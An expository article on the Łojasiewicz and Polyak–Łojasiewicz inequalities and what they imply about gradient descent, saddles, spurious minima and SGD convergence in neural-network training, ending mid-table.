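# The Łojasiewicz inequality in deep learning: what it says about local minima and what it leaves open about training dynamics

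## Gradient descent and the points where it can stop

The Łojasiewicz inequality, a result in mathematical analysis, limits how flat a function can be at a given height. The Polish mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz published it in 1963 in a paper on the geometry of analytic sets. Machine-learning researchers now use it, and a stronger version of it, to explain why gradient descent so often succeeds in training neural networks even though the function being minimised is far from bowl-shaped.

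### The loss and the algorithm

A neural network computes an output from an input by a formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Collect these p numbers in one vector x, and write Fᵢ(x) for the network's output on the i-th training input. If bᵢ is the correct answer for that input, the squared loss over n data points is

f(x) = ½ Σᵢ (Fᵢ(x) − bᵢ)².

A loss of zero means the network reproduces every training answer exactly. Some definitions omit the factor of one half or divide by n, which rescales the loss without moving its minima. The data are fixed during training, so f depends only on the parameters. We denote by f* the infimum of f, the largest number that f never goes below, and by S the set of parameters where f equals f*.

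The gradient ∇f(x), the vector of partial derivatives of f, points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent starts somewhere, usually at random, and repeatedly steps the opposite way:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ).

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. In practice, engineers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of the data at each step, but the theory is simpler with the full gradient, and simpler still in the limit where η shrinks to zero. In that limit, the steps merge into a continuous path called gradient flow, which obeys x′(t) = −∇f(x(t)). By the chain rule, the loss along this path changes at the rate −‖∇f(x(t))‖² (Chewi, 2026, *Lectures on Optimization*), so it falls wherever the gradient is not zero.

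Steps of finite size can overshoot. On f(x) = (L/2)x² the gradient is Lx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − ηL. With η = 1/L the first step lands on the minimum; with η above 2/L every step ends farther from the minimum than it began. To rule this out, theorists usually assume that f is L-smooth, meaning that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

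Network losses tend to satisfy this only on bounded regions of parameter space, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another and the curvature grows as the weights grow.

Where the assumption holds, each step decreases f by a guaranteed amount if η is small enough. To first order, the step from xₖ lowers f by η‖∇f(xₖ)‖², and curvature can reduce this decrease by at most (L/2)η²‖∇f(xₖ)‖². If η is no larger than 1/L, at least half of the first-order decrease remains, so f(xₖ₊₁) ≤ f(xₖ) − (η/2)‖∇f(xₖ)‖². Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, sum this inequality over all steps. The total decrease cannot exceed f(x₀) − f*, so the squared gradient norms have a finite sum and the gradients must tend to zero. The argument does not require convexity, but the rate it guarantees is slow. The bound on the smallest gradient norm over N steps shrinks only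 like 1/√N, so reaching a gradient ten times smaller may take a hundred times as many steps.

A small gradient does not guarantee that a function is near its infimum. Bandeira and colleagues give the example f(x) = ε log(1 + eˣ), whose slope is below ε everywhere. Its infimum is 0, yet at x = 1000/ε its value is about 1000. A Łojasiewicz inequality provides the missing link by relating the slope to the function's value above the infimum.

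### Kinds of critical point

A critical point of the loss is a point where its gradient is zero. Gradient descent that starts at a critical point never moves, and under the assumptions above, it can converge only to critical points. These points differ greatly in quality.

A global minimum is a point of S, where the loss is as low as possible. A local minimum only has to be at least as low as every point in some neighbourhood of it, and it is spurious if its loss is above f*. For example, f(x) = 3x⁴ + 4x³ − 12x² + 32 has derivative 12x(x − 1)(x + 2), so its critical points are a global minimum at −2 with value 0, a local maximum at 0 with value 32, and a spurious minimum at 1 with value 27. Gradient flow converges to −2 from any negative start and to 1 from any positive start.

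With more than one parameter there are also saddles. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) defines a saddle as a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. Bandeira and colleagues use a narrower definition that requires upward curvature in one direction and downward curvature in another. The wider definition is more useful for networks because it includes saddles that curvature alone cannot identify.

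The Hessian of f is its matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues measure the curvature of f along a set of perpendicular directions. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at a critical point, f decreases in some direction from that point. A saddle with a negative eigenvalue is called strict. At a non-strict saddle, which has none, finding a direction of descent requires third or higher derivatives.

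| Function | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | The origin is |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2, 2 | a global minimum |
| x² − y² | 2, −2 | a strict saddle |
| x³ | 0 | a non-strict saddle |
| x⁴ − y⁴ | 0, 0 | a non-strict saddle |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | 0, 0 | a global minimum |

The last two functions both have zero Hessian at the origin, but only one has a minimum there, so no test based on second derivatives can distinguish them.

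The two sorts of saddle also affect gradient flow differently. Near the strict saddle of x² − y², the x-coordinate shrinks like e⁻²ᵗ and the y-coordinate grows like e²ᵗ. Only starting points on the line y = 0 lead to the saddle, and a random start has probability zero of lying on that line. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends this to smooth functions in general, showing that with a small enough constant step, a random start has probability zero of leading to any given strict saddle. Strict saddles can still be plentiful. Downhill's *Gradient flows and the Łojasiewicz inequality, with an application to higher-order criticality*, a post on an optimisation blog, proves that if f is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, then every saddle of f has at least one gradient-flow path ending at it.

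The same guarantee does not hold for non-strict saddles. For x³ the flow is x′ = −3x², so every path that starts on the positive half of the line converges slowly to 0, which is not a minimum. Even where almost every path escapes, it can take a very long time. Starting at y = 0.001, just off the saddle, the flow reaches y = 1 after about 3.5 units of time on x² − y² and about 125,000 on x⁴ − y⁴.

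### More parameters than equations

The minima so far have been single points, which is misleading for modern networks. Fitting n data points exactly means solving n equations, Fᵢ(x) = bᵢ, in p unknowns. When p > n, the network is over-parameterised and the solutions usually form a continuum.

The smallest case is a network that multiplies its input by a weight x and then by a weight y, trained on a single example with input 1 and target 1. The loss is ½(xy − 1)², which is zero along the whole curve xy = 1. The only other critical point is the origin, a strict saddle where the loss is ½.

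*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves the general version of this count. Each equation should remove one dimension, so n equations should leave p − n. Coincidences in the data can make this count wrong, but after an arbitrarily small change to the answers, S is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension p − n. It is not empty when the network is wide enough. For a suitable activation function (the nonlinear step between layers), one hidden layer with as many units as there are data points can fit any answers exactly, provided that no two inputs are the same. If each example has ten outputs, it contributes ten equations, so a network with a million parameters and 50,000 such examples would have a 500,000-dimensional surface of perfect fits.

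At each point of this surface, the Hessian has n positive eigenvalues and p − n zero ones. The zero eigenvalues correspond to directions along the surface, where the loss does not change. In the two-weight network, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0 at the point (1, 1), and 100.01 and 0 at the point (10, 0.1). Both points have zero loss, but the curvature across the surface is about fifty times as large at the second.

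Parameters with equal training loss can also behave differently on other inputs. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) point out in *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* that even linear regression with two features can have infinitely many solutions. Suppose a model predicts xu + yv from the features (u, v), and the only training example has features (1, 1) and answer 1. Every pair (x, y) with x + y = 1 fits this example, but for a new input (1, 0), the pair (1, 0) predicts 1 and the pair (0, 1) predicts 0. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) similarly observes that network parameters that all reproduce the training data may give different predictions on other inputs.

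### Can it end badly, and if not, what is still unknown?

The first half of the problem is whether gradient descent can end at a bad critical point. For arbitrary functions it can, and no other method does much better. Chewi quotes a lower bound for functions on the d-dimensional unit cube whose values at any two points differ by at most L times the largest difference between the points' coordinates. Any deterministic method that only evaluates f needs at least ⌊L/(2ε)⌋ᵈ evaluations to guarantee a value within ε of the minimum. For L = 1, ε = 0.05 and 100 parameters, that is 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations.

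Despite this worst case, gradient descent often finds global minima of the training loss in deep learning. *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks* (2022) notes this success, and also that even certifying that a point is a local minimum can be computationally intractable. The absence of spurious minima cannot be the whole reason for the success. Deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, have no spurious minima. But *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) reports that several groups have proved that deep nonlinear networks always have them, under assumptions weak enough to include some networks in real use. Any explanation must therefore address the region that training passes through, and cannot rely on the shape of the whole landscape.

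Even if every run ends at a global minimum, it is still open which minimum it reaches and how long it takes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes work on how a network's parameterisation and training dynamics bias which predictor training selects. In the regression example, changing the starting point alone can change which minimum training reaches. Gradient flow on ½(x + y − 1)² moves both coordinates by equal amounts, so from (0, 0) it ends at (½, ½) and from (3, 0) it ends at (2, −1). Both solutions have zero training loss, but for the new input (1, 0) the first predicts ½ and the second predicts 2.

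Achour and colleagues fitted a linear network of depth five to random data with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. They started some runs near a strict saddle and others near a non-strict one, at a distance of about a tenth of the saddle's norm. The runs near the strict saddle left quickly. Most of those near the non-strict saddle stayed on a plateau for many epochs (passes through the data), and anyone who stopped them there could not have told the plateau from a global minimum. The experiment shows that such plateaus can be long, but it does not show how often ordinary training meets them, because the network was small and the starting points were hand-picked.

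Three conditions named after Łojasiewicz differ in how much they imply about where gradient descent can stop. The local inequality holds near every critical point of a real-analytic function, including saddles and spurious minima. It implies that a bounded gradient flow converges to a single point, but that point need not be a global minimum. The global Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition makes every critical point a global minimum, so, as Karimi and colleagues stress, it cannot hold for standard neural networks. An intermediate version requires the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition on only part of parameter space. For very wide networks, *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) relies on this version in a ball around a random starting point.

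## The local inequality for analytic functions

Łojasiewicz proved his inequality for real-analytic functions. If f is such a function and x̄ is one of its critical points, there are a constant C and an exponent θ, with ½ ≤ θ < 1, such that

|f(x) − f(x̄)|^θ ≤ C‖∇f(x)‖

for every x in some neighbourhood of x̄. The left side depends on how far the loss at x is from its value at x̄, and the right side on the slope at x. A point in the neighbourhood with a small gradient must therefore have a loss close to f(x̄). The theorem covers critical points of every kind, including those that lie on a continuum of others, but it gives no values for C and θ and no size for the neighbourhood.

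Optimisation researchers were slow to take up the inequality. The bibliography in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Lojasiewicz inequality* lists the 1963 paper as three pages in the proceedings of a conference on partial differential equations. Łojasiewicz's application of the inequality to gradient flow takes up three pages in a 1984 Bologna seminar volume. Researchers who study evolving surfaces picked up the 1984 paper in the early 1990s, according to Mahony, Absil and Andrews's 2004 slides, *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*.

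Many network losses are analytic. Dereich and Kassing (2021), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent schemes for Lojasiewicz-landscapes*, prove this for networks with softplus, sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent activations when the loss function is analytic and the data are bounded. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which maps x to max(0, x). It has a corner at zero, so networks that use it need an extension of the theorem.

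### The exponent

For f(x) = x², the square root of f is |x| and the slope is 2|x|, so the inequality holds at 0 with θ = ½ and C = ½. For f(x) = x⁴, f to the power ¾ is |x|³ and the slope is 4|x|³, so θ = ¾ and C = ¼. No smaller exponent works for x⁴. With θ = ½, for example, the inequality would be x² ≤ 4C|x|³, which fails close to 0. In general, xᵏ has exponent 1 − 1/k, and *Convergence problems in nonlocal dynamics with nonlinearity* (2022) describes the same link between the exponent and the order to which f − f(x̄) vanishes. The saddle x⁴ − y⁴ also has exponent ¾.

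If the inequality holds with one exponent, it also holds with any larger one close enough to x̄, because raising a number below 1 to a higher power makes it smaller. "The exponent" therefore means the smallest that works. At a minimum of a non-constant smooth function, it is at least ½, because a gradient step of size 1/L lowers f by at least ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L) and cannot take f below its minimum value, so ‖∇f(x)‖ is at most √(2L(f(x) − f(x̄))). Conventions differ between papers. *Exponential convergence of Sobolev gradient descent for a class of nonlinear eigenproblems* (2019), for example, uses an exponent of at most ½, which corresponds to 1 − θ here.

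With several variables, the exponent is hard to compute. Downhill quotes D'Acunto and Kurdyka's result that θ = 1 − (3k)⁻ᵈ always works for a polynomial of degree k in d variables. The loss ½(xy − 1)² of the two-weight network has degree 4, so this bound gives 143/144, but the true exponent is ½ at every critical point, both at the origin and along the curve xy = 1. For a network with a million parameters, the bound is so close to 1 that it has no practical use.

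### Why a bounded path has finite length

Suppose that gradient flow x(t) stays in the neighbourhood of x̄ from time t₁ to time t₂, and that its loss stays above f(x̄) during that time. Let h(t) = f(x(t)) − f(x̄) be the excess loss.

1. The loss falls at the rate ‖∇f‖². The flow moves at speed ‖x′‖ = ‖∇f‖, so h′ = −‖∇f‖‖x′‖.
2. By the chain rule, the derivative of h^(1−θ) is (1−θ)h^(−θ)h′, which equals −(1−θ)h^(−θ)‖∇f‖‖x′‖.
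3. The Łojasiewicz inequality gives ‖∇f‖ ≥ h^θ/C. The powers of h cancel, so the derivative of h^(1−θ) is at most −((1−θ)/C)‖x′‖.
4. Integrating the speed ‖x′‖ from t₁ to t₂ gives the length of the path. It is at most C/(1−θ) times h(t₁)^(1−θ) − h(t₂)^(1−θ), and hence at most C/(1−θ) times h(t₁)^(1−θ).

For each unit of distance the trajectory travels, h^(1−θ) falls by at least (1−θ)/C. Since h^(1−θ) can't go below zero, the length of the trajectory is at most C/(1−θ) times the starting value of h^(1−θ). For x² and x⁴, C/(1−θ) equals 1 and the bound is |x₀|, which is exactly the distance from the start to the minimum.

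If the trajectory is bounded, it converges. A bounded path keeps returning arbitrarily close to some point x̄, which is critical, and the loss decreases towards f(x̄). Eventually the path is so close to x̄, and h so small, that the distance to x̄ plus the length bound is less than the radius of the neighbourhood. After that the path cannot leave the neighbourhood, because the length bound is too small for it to reach the edge. Its total length is therefore finite, so it converges to x̄. Without the boundedness assumption, the theorem as Mahony and his coauthors state it also allows the norm of x(t) to tend to infinity.

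Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005) extended this to algorithms with finite steps. Their main requirement is that each step lowers f by at least σ‖∇f(xₖ)‖‖xₖ₊₁ − xₖ‖ for some fixed σ > 0. Gradient descent with η ≤ 1/L satisfies this with σ = ½, since each step has length η‖∇f(xₖ)‖ and lowers f by at least (η/2)‖∇f(xₖ)‖². *Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics* (2026) applies their result to modern Hopfield networks, associative memories that recall a stored pattern by descending an energy function. The energy is analytic and the iterates stay bounded, so each run converges to a single critical point.

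### How fast the loss falls

The same ingredients give a rate. Since h′ = −‖∇f‖² and ‖∇f‖ ≥ h^θ/C, the height satisfies h′ ≤ −h^(2θ)/C².

If θ = ½, this reads h′ ≤ −h/C², so h(t) ≤ h(0)e^(−t/C²). Optimisation papers call such exponential decay "linear convergence", because the logarithm of the error falls along a straight line. If θ > ½, dividing by h^(2θ) and integrating gives

h(t) ≤ ((2θ−1)t/C²)^(−1/(2θ−1)),

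so the loss falls only like a power of t. For x⁴, the values θ = ¾ and C = ¼ give h(t) ≤ 1/(64t²). The exact solution of x′ = −4x³ has loss 1/(x₀⁻² + 8t)², which approaches the same expression as t grows. Starting from x = 1, the flow brings the loss down to 10⁻⁸ after about 4.6 units of time on x² and about 1,250 on x⁴.

Distance to the limit shrinks more slowly still, since the remaining length is at most a constant times h^(1−θ).

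| Function | θ | Loss falls like | Distance falls like | To get ten times closer takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1/2 | e^(−4t) | e^(−2t) | 1.15 more units of time |
| x⁴ | 3/4 | t^(−2) | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as long |
| x⁶ | 5/6 | t^(−3/2) | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as long |
| x¹⁰ | 9/10 | t^(−5/4) | t^(−1/8) | 100 million times as long |

As θ approaches 1, the guaranteed rate for the loss worsens only to about 1/t, while the rate for the distance disappears. A low loss therefore does not show that the parameters have nearly stopped changing. Changing the algorithm can reduce the slowdown at a flat minimum but not remove it completely. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (Rebjock and Boumal, 2024) notes that Newton's method, which uses second derivatives and normally converges faster than exponentially near a minimum, converges only exponentially on x⁴.

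### A smooth function on which the flow never settles

It is not enough for f to have derivatives of every order. In 1944 Curry described a surface that is zero on the unit circle and positive elsewhere, with a gully outside the circle that winds around it infinitely often. A descending path follows the gully and comes arbitrarily close to every point of the circle. Mahony and his coauthors give an explicit formula for a similar surface, the "Mexican hat". In polar coordinates (r, φ), f is 0 for r ≥ 1, and for r < 1

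f = e^(−1/(1−r²)) · [1 − (4r⁴/(4r⁴ + (1−r²)⁴)) · sin(φ − 1/(1−r²))].

The function is infinitely differentiable, and every point on or outside the unit circle is a global minimum. One gradient-flow path satisfies φ = 1/(1−r²). As r approaches 1, the angle φ grows without bound, so the path circles forever while its loss tends to zero. The path stays inside the unit disc but has infinite length and does not converge.

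On this path the sine is zero, so the loss is e^(−1/(1−r²)). The slope comes almost entirely from the sine term and is nearly equal to the loss. An inequality |f|^θ ≤ C‖∇f‖ would then require |f|^θ ≤ C|f|, which fails near the circle for every θ below 1. If θ = 1 were allowed, the length proof would involve ln h in place of h^(1−θ), and because ln h has no lower bound, the proof would not bound the path's length.

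The example has little bearing on computations, because by the time the angle reaches 20π, after ten turns, the loss and the slope are both about 5 × 10⁻²⁸. Mahony and his coauthors remark that descent algorithms converge to single points in practice and that counterexamples are rare.

### Kurdyka's extension

Analyticity is stronger than necessary. The Mexican hat function fails because it oscillates endlessly, and Kurdyka (1998), in *On gradients of functions definable in o-minimal structures*, showed that excluding such oscillation is enough. An o-minimal structure is a collection of sets in Euclidean spaces that contains the solution sets of polynomial inequalities and is closed under finite unions, complements, products and projections. On the real line it may contain only finite unions of points and intervals. A function is definable if its graph belongs to the collection. No o-minimal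 structure contains the graph of sin(1/x) near 0, because the function has infinitely many zeros there, but Wilkie proved in 1991 that the exponential function is definable in one.

For a differentiable, positive, definable f on a bounded open set, Kurdyka proved that there is an increasing function Ψ of one variable such that

‖∇(Ψ∘f)(x)‖ ≥ c > 0 wherever f(x) is small enough.

In other words, after a suitable rescaling Ψ of the height axis, the graph has a slope of at least c everywhere just above height 0. Łojasiewicz's inequality is the case Ψ(s) = s^(1−θ). The general form also covers e^(−1/x²), which is too flat at 0 to satisfy Łojasiewicz's inequality for any θ below 1. With Ψ(s) = 1/√(ln(1/s)), the rescaled function is |x|, whose slope has absolute value 1 away from 0.

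Kurdyka's proof selects a curve that passes, at each small height, through a point where the gradient norm is less than twice the smallest possible at that height. Because the function and the curve are definable, the curve can be parametrized so that its speed is at most some constant B and the height increases along it. Let Ψ convert a height into the parameter at which the curve reaches it. The height grows along the curve at a rate of at most B times the gradient norm, so the slope of Ψ∘f is at least 1/B on the curve. Every other point at the same height has a gradient norm more than half as large, so the slope there is at least 1/(2B).

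Rescaling the values of f changes the speed of gradient flow but not its path, so the length argument carries over. Kurdyka obtained a single length bound that holds for every trajectory in a bounded region, and showed that the gradient can approach zero at only finitely many values of f there. Training that stays in such a region can therefore stall at only finitely many loss values. Without an explicit Ψ, the theorem gives no convergence rate.

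Kurdyka's theorem requires the function to be differentiable. *The complexity of first-order optimization methods from a metric perspective* (2023) proves a version for non-smooth definable functions, with the steepest local rate of descent in place of the gradient norm. The squared loss of a ReLU network is piecewise polynomial in the network's parameters and therefore definable.

### The inequality also holds at bad critical points

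The local inequality measures the loss relative to f(x̄), its value at the critical point itself, which need not be f*. The quartic from the previous section, 3x⁴ + 4x³ − 12x² + 32, has a spurious minimum at x = 1. Near that point, f(x) − 27 is about 18(x − 1)² and the slope is about 36|x − 1|, so the inequality holds with θ = ½, the best possible exponent, and any C a little above 0.12. Gradient flow started nearby converges exponentially fast to a point whose loss is 27, although the global minimum is 0. The inequality therefore does not rule out spurious minima, and where one exists, it helps to prove that nearby runs converge to it or to a point close to it.

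*On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems* (Absil and Kurdyka, 2006) proves that a critical point of an analytic function f is stable under gradient flow if and only if it is a local minimum, whether or not it is global. A point is stable if every path that starts close enough to it stays as close as desired. The length bound shows that local minima are stable, because a path that starts near one has little height to lose and so cannot travel far. Both directions fail for functions that are only infinitely differentiable. Absil and Kurdyka built such a function with a local minimum at the origin, where some paths that start arbitrarily close to the origin escape to infinity.

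With finite steps, a run can jump out of a shallow basin, because a large step may carry the iterate over the rim to a point with lower loss. Absil, Mahony and Andrews wrongly stated in 2005 that a local minimum also captures the iterates of their descent methods. Absil and colleagues have since published a correction, crediting Quentin Rebjock with finding the error. The claim holds if the steps shrink to zero as the iterate approaches the minimum. Gradient descent with fixed η meets this condition because each step has length η‖∇f(x)‖.

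Every saddle of an analytic function is also the limit of some gradient-flow path, and the Łojasiewicz inequality is the main tool in Downhill's proof of this. The proof starts with a sequence of points that converge to the saddle, each with loss slightly above the saddle's. By the length bound, the downhill path from each point reaches the saddle's height within a short distance. Followed backwards, each path meets a small fixed sphere around the saddle. The meeting points have an accumulation point on the sphere, and the downhill path from there ends at the saddle. The result can fail without analyticity. For sin(6π/x)e^(−1/x²), extended by 0 at x = 0, the origin is a saddle, but there are other critical points arbitrarily close on both sides, and they stop every path before it reaches the origin.

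A non-strict saddle can attract a whole region of starting points, as the saddle of x³ does, but not every non-strict saddle does so. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) gives a test for analytic functions. It writes the position relative to the saddle as a distance r times a direction u, so that f changes by rᵏp(u) to leading order, where k is the degree of the lowest-order non-zero terms of the Taylor series and p comes from those terms. Rescaling the gradient field then makes it possible to analyse the behaviour near the saddle in terms of directions and decide whether the set of starting points attracted to the saddle has measure zero.

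### Paths that run off to infinity

The convergence theorem does not rule out parameters that grow without limit, which are common in classification. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With one parameter x and one example, this loss can take the form log(1 + e^(−x)). Its infimum is 0, but no finite x attains it. Gradient flow from x = 0 satisfies x + eˣ = t + 1, so x grows roughly like ln t and the loss falls roughly like 1/t. At t = 10⁶, x is about 13.8. The divergence is harmless here because the loss tends to its infimum.

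It is not always harmless. Josz and Li (2023), in *Certifying the Absence of Spurious Local Minima at Infinity*, consider the loss

(x₁y₁ − 1)² + (x₂y₁ − 1)² + (x₂y₂ − 1)²,

which arises from filling in the missing entry of a 2 × 2 matrix whose three known entries are all 1. The critical points are the global minima, with loss 0, and strict saddles with losses 2 and 3. There is no spurious local minimum, so one would expect gradient descent from a random start to reach loss 0. Josz and Li ran it ten times with step size 0.01, starting from points drawn uniformly from [−1, 1]⁴, and three runs got stuck.

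The loss has a spurious local minimum at infinity. Along the path x₁ = T, y₁ = 1/T, x₂ = −1/T, y₂ = −T, the first and third terms vanish and the loss is (1 + 1/T²)². As T grows, the loss decreases towards 1, which is well above the global minimum. Josz and Li define a spurious local minimum at infinity as an unbounded closed set on which the loss is no higher than at any surrounding point, while its infimum over the set is above f*. Checking gradients and Hessians at critical points cannot reveal such a set. They also recall an attempt to remove all spurious minima from a wide class of networks by adding one exponential neuron, which other researchers soon found only sends the minima to infinity.

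Josz and Li proved that under mild conditions, which definable losses usually meet, a function with bounded trajectories and no spurious local minima also has no spurious local minima at infinity. They verified this for some problems, including deep linear networks, but for most networks boundedness is an assumption. In *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients*, Patel and Berahas (2024) point out that data-science problems do not generally satisfy either this assumption or the usual alternative, a globally Lipschitz gradient.

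One remedy is to add an L2 regularisation penalty (a/2)‖x‖² to the loss. Dereich and Kassing note that the iterates stay bounded if a is large enough. However, the minima of the penalised loss generally differ from those of the original.

### Noisy gradients

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from random batches of data, so the loss does not fall at every step and the length argument does not apply directly. With persistent noise and a constant step size, the iterates generally keep fluctuating, so convergence theorems assume that the step size shrinks, usually like n^(−γ) at step n.

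If the set of critical points contains no continuum, standard conditions on the steps and the noise imply that bounded SGD converges to one point. In over-parameterised networks the set does contain a continuum, so Dereich and Kassing use the local Łojasiewicz inequality instead. They prove that if the errors have mean zero and bounded size, and 2/3 < γ ≤ 1, then with probability one every run that stays bounded converges to a single critical point. The theorem also covers SGD with momentum, which averages past gradients. An earlier theorem by Tadić required γ > ¾.

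The lower limit on γ seems to be close to the best possible. Dereich and Kassing relate SGD to a continuous process with fading noise, and at the corresponding threshold there is an example of such a process that circles a sphere forever, much like the path on the Mexican hat. If γ > 1, the step sizes have a finite sum, and the iterates may converge to a point that is not critical. Even within the permitted range, the limit may be a saddle or a spurious minimum. The theorem also describes only the limit of infinitely many steps, whereas real training runs stop after a finite number and often hold the step size constant for long periods.

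Proving a convergence rate requires stronger assumptions. Węgrzyn (2026), in *Convergence rate of stochastic gradient descent under Łojasiewicz conditions*, assumes that ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ c(f(x) − f*)^β for every x, with β between ½ and 1. This global condition excludes spurious minima, and it reduces to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition when β = ½. In that case, with noise of constant size and step sizes proportional to n^(−γ), the excess loss falls faster than n^(−ρ) for every ρ below 2γ − 1, so the guarantee approaches 1/n as γ approaches 1. For β = ¾, which is the value for f(x) = x⁴, the best choice is γ = ¾ and the guarantee is just short of n^(−1/2). Without noise, gradient descent with a small fixed step achieves n^(−2) on x⁴.

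Węgrzyn also found that two earlier papers had proved rates for β > ½ under assumptions that only constant functions satisfy. Both assumed a globally Lipschitz gradient, which gives ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2L(f(x) − f*). Together with the global condition, this bounds (f(x) − f*)^(2β) by a constant times f(x) − f*, so f is bounded above because 2β > 1. A differentiable function that is bounded above has points where its value is close to its supremum and its gradient is close to zero. At those points the global condition forces f to be close to f*, so the supremum equals f* and f is constant. Węgrzyn's theorem for β > ½ instead assumes that the iterates stay in a fixed bounded region.

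Węgrzyn simulated the case β = 1 with 10,000 trajectories of 100,000 steps each and measured faster decay than the theorem guarantees. With γ = ¾ and noise of constant size, the error fell like n^(−0.53), compared with a guarantee of about n^(−0.25). The test function behaves like x²/2 near its minimum, where the more favourable exponent ½ also holds. The gap may therefore come from the choice of function, and it does not show whether the guarantee is sharp for larger exponents.

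## The global Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

The local inequality compares the slope near a critical point with the loss relative to that point, so it holds at spurious minima as well as at global ones. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition removes this weakness. A function f satisfies it if there is a constant μ > 0 such that

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*) for every x.

The condition is the local inequality with θ = ½ and μ = 1/(2C²), except that the reference value is the global infimum f* and the same constant must hold at every point, however far from a minimum. Wherever the loss exceeds f* by h, the gradient norm is at least √(2μh).

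An L-smooth function cannot satisfy the inequality globally with an exponent θ > ½ unless it is constant. Węgrzyn's argument in the previous section shows this, and *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds under α-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2026) gives another proof that follows the gradient uphill. Along this path the excess loss h grows at the rate ‖∇f‖², which is at least h^(2θ)/C². If θ > ½ and f is not constant, h would reach infinity in finite time. This is impossible because the gradient of an L-smooth function grows at most linearly with distance. With θ = ½, the bound gives exponential growth, which smoothness allows.

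### Every critical point is a global minimum

At a critical point the left side of the condition is zero, so μ(f(x) − f*) ≤ 0. Since μ is positive and f never goes below f*, f(x) = f*. A function that satisfies the condition therefore has no spurious minima, saddles or peaks.

The quartic 3x⁴ + 4x³ − 12x² + 32 fails the condition at x = 1, where the left side is 0 and the right side is 27μ. The two-weight network fails it at the origin, a saddle with loss ½. Standard neural networks generally fail it too, because they also have critical points that are not global minima.

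A function can have no bad critical points and still violate the condition. The only critical point of x⁴ is its minimum, but its exponent there is ¾, so the condition fails close to 0. The classification loss log(1 + e^(−x)) has no critical points, but for large x its squared slope is about e^(−2x) while its value is about e^(−x), so no single μ works. Garrigos and Gower (2024) note in their *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* that losses of this type satisfy the inequality on every bounded set but not on the whole space.

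The condition also prevents gradient flow from running off to infinity. The length bound of the previous section, with θ = ½, becomes √(2h/μ) for a path that starts at excess loss h. Because the inequality now holds everywhere, the path can never leave the region where the bound applies. Gradient flow from any starting point thus converges to a global minimum at most √(2h/μ) away. Put the other way round, the loss rises at least quadratically with the distance from the minimiser set S:

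f(x) − f* ≥ (μ/2) dist(x, S)².

### The rate of gradient descent

Suppose that f is also L-smooth and take η = 1/L. Each step lowers f by at least ‖∇f(xₖ)‖²/(2L), and the PL condition makes ‖∇f(xₖ)‖² at least 2μ(f(xₖ) − f*). The step therefore removes at least a fraction μ/L of the excess loss:

f(xₖ₊₁) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)(f(xₖ) − f*).

Applying this k times gives a factor of (1 − μ/L)ᵏ. The proof never uses convexity, and Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, point out that it is simpler than the usual proof for strongly convex functions. (L/μ) ln((f(x₀) − f*)/ε) steps are enough to bring the excess loss below ε. This bound is proportional to the condition number L/μ, which is at least 1 because smoothness gives ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2L(f(x) − f*).

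For any other step size η below 2/L, the same argument gives the factor 1 − μη(2 − Lη), which is smallest at η = 1/L. Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2022) found a better factor in *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization*. They used performance estimation, which treats the search for the worst possible function as an optimisation problem. Hong and Ling (2026) analysed many steps together in *Multi-Step Performance Estimation for Gradient Descent under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz Condition*. For η between √3/L and 2/L, their bound eventually shrinks faster than the best one-step bound applied repeatedly. The exact worst case is still unknown, because nobody has an exact test for whether a finite list of points, function values and gradients can come from a smooth PL function.

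Abbaszadehpeivasti and colleagues also proved that the condition is necessary for linear convergence to the optimal value. This is easy to show when every step, from any starting point, removes at least a fraction c of the excess loss f(x) − f*. By smoothness, a step of size 1/L lowers f by at most 3‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), so c(f(x) − f*) ≤ 3‖∇f(x)‖²/(2L), which is the PL condition with μ = cL/3.

### A non-convex example

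The standard example is f(x) = x² + 3sin²x, which has its minimum value 0 at x = 0. Its slope is 2x + 3 sin 2x. Its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos 2x, ranges from −4 to 8, so f is not convex and L = 8. The slope is zero only at x = 0. For x > 0, a zero would require 2x = −3 sin 2x, but the right side is positive only when 2x > π and never exceeds 3, so the two sides cannot be equal.

Karimi and colleagues give μ = 1/32 for this function. Each step of gradient descent with step size 1/8 is then guaranteed to multiply the loss by at most 1 − 1/256, which gives a millionfold reduction within about 3,500 steps. Starting from x = 3, gradient descent achieves this reduction in nine steps.

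| Step | x | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
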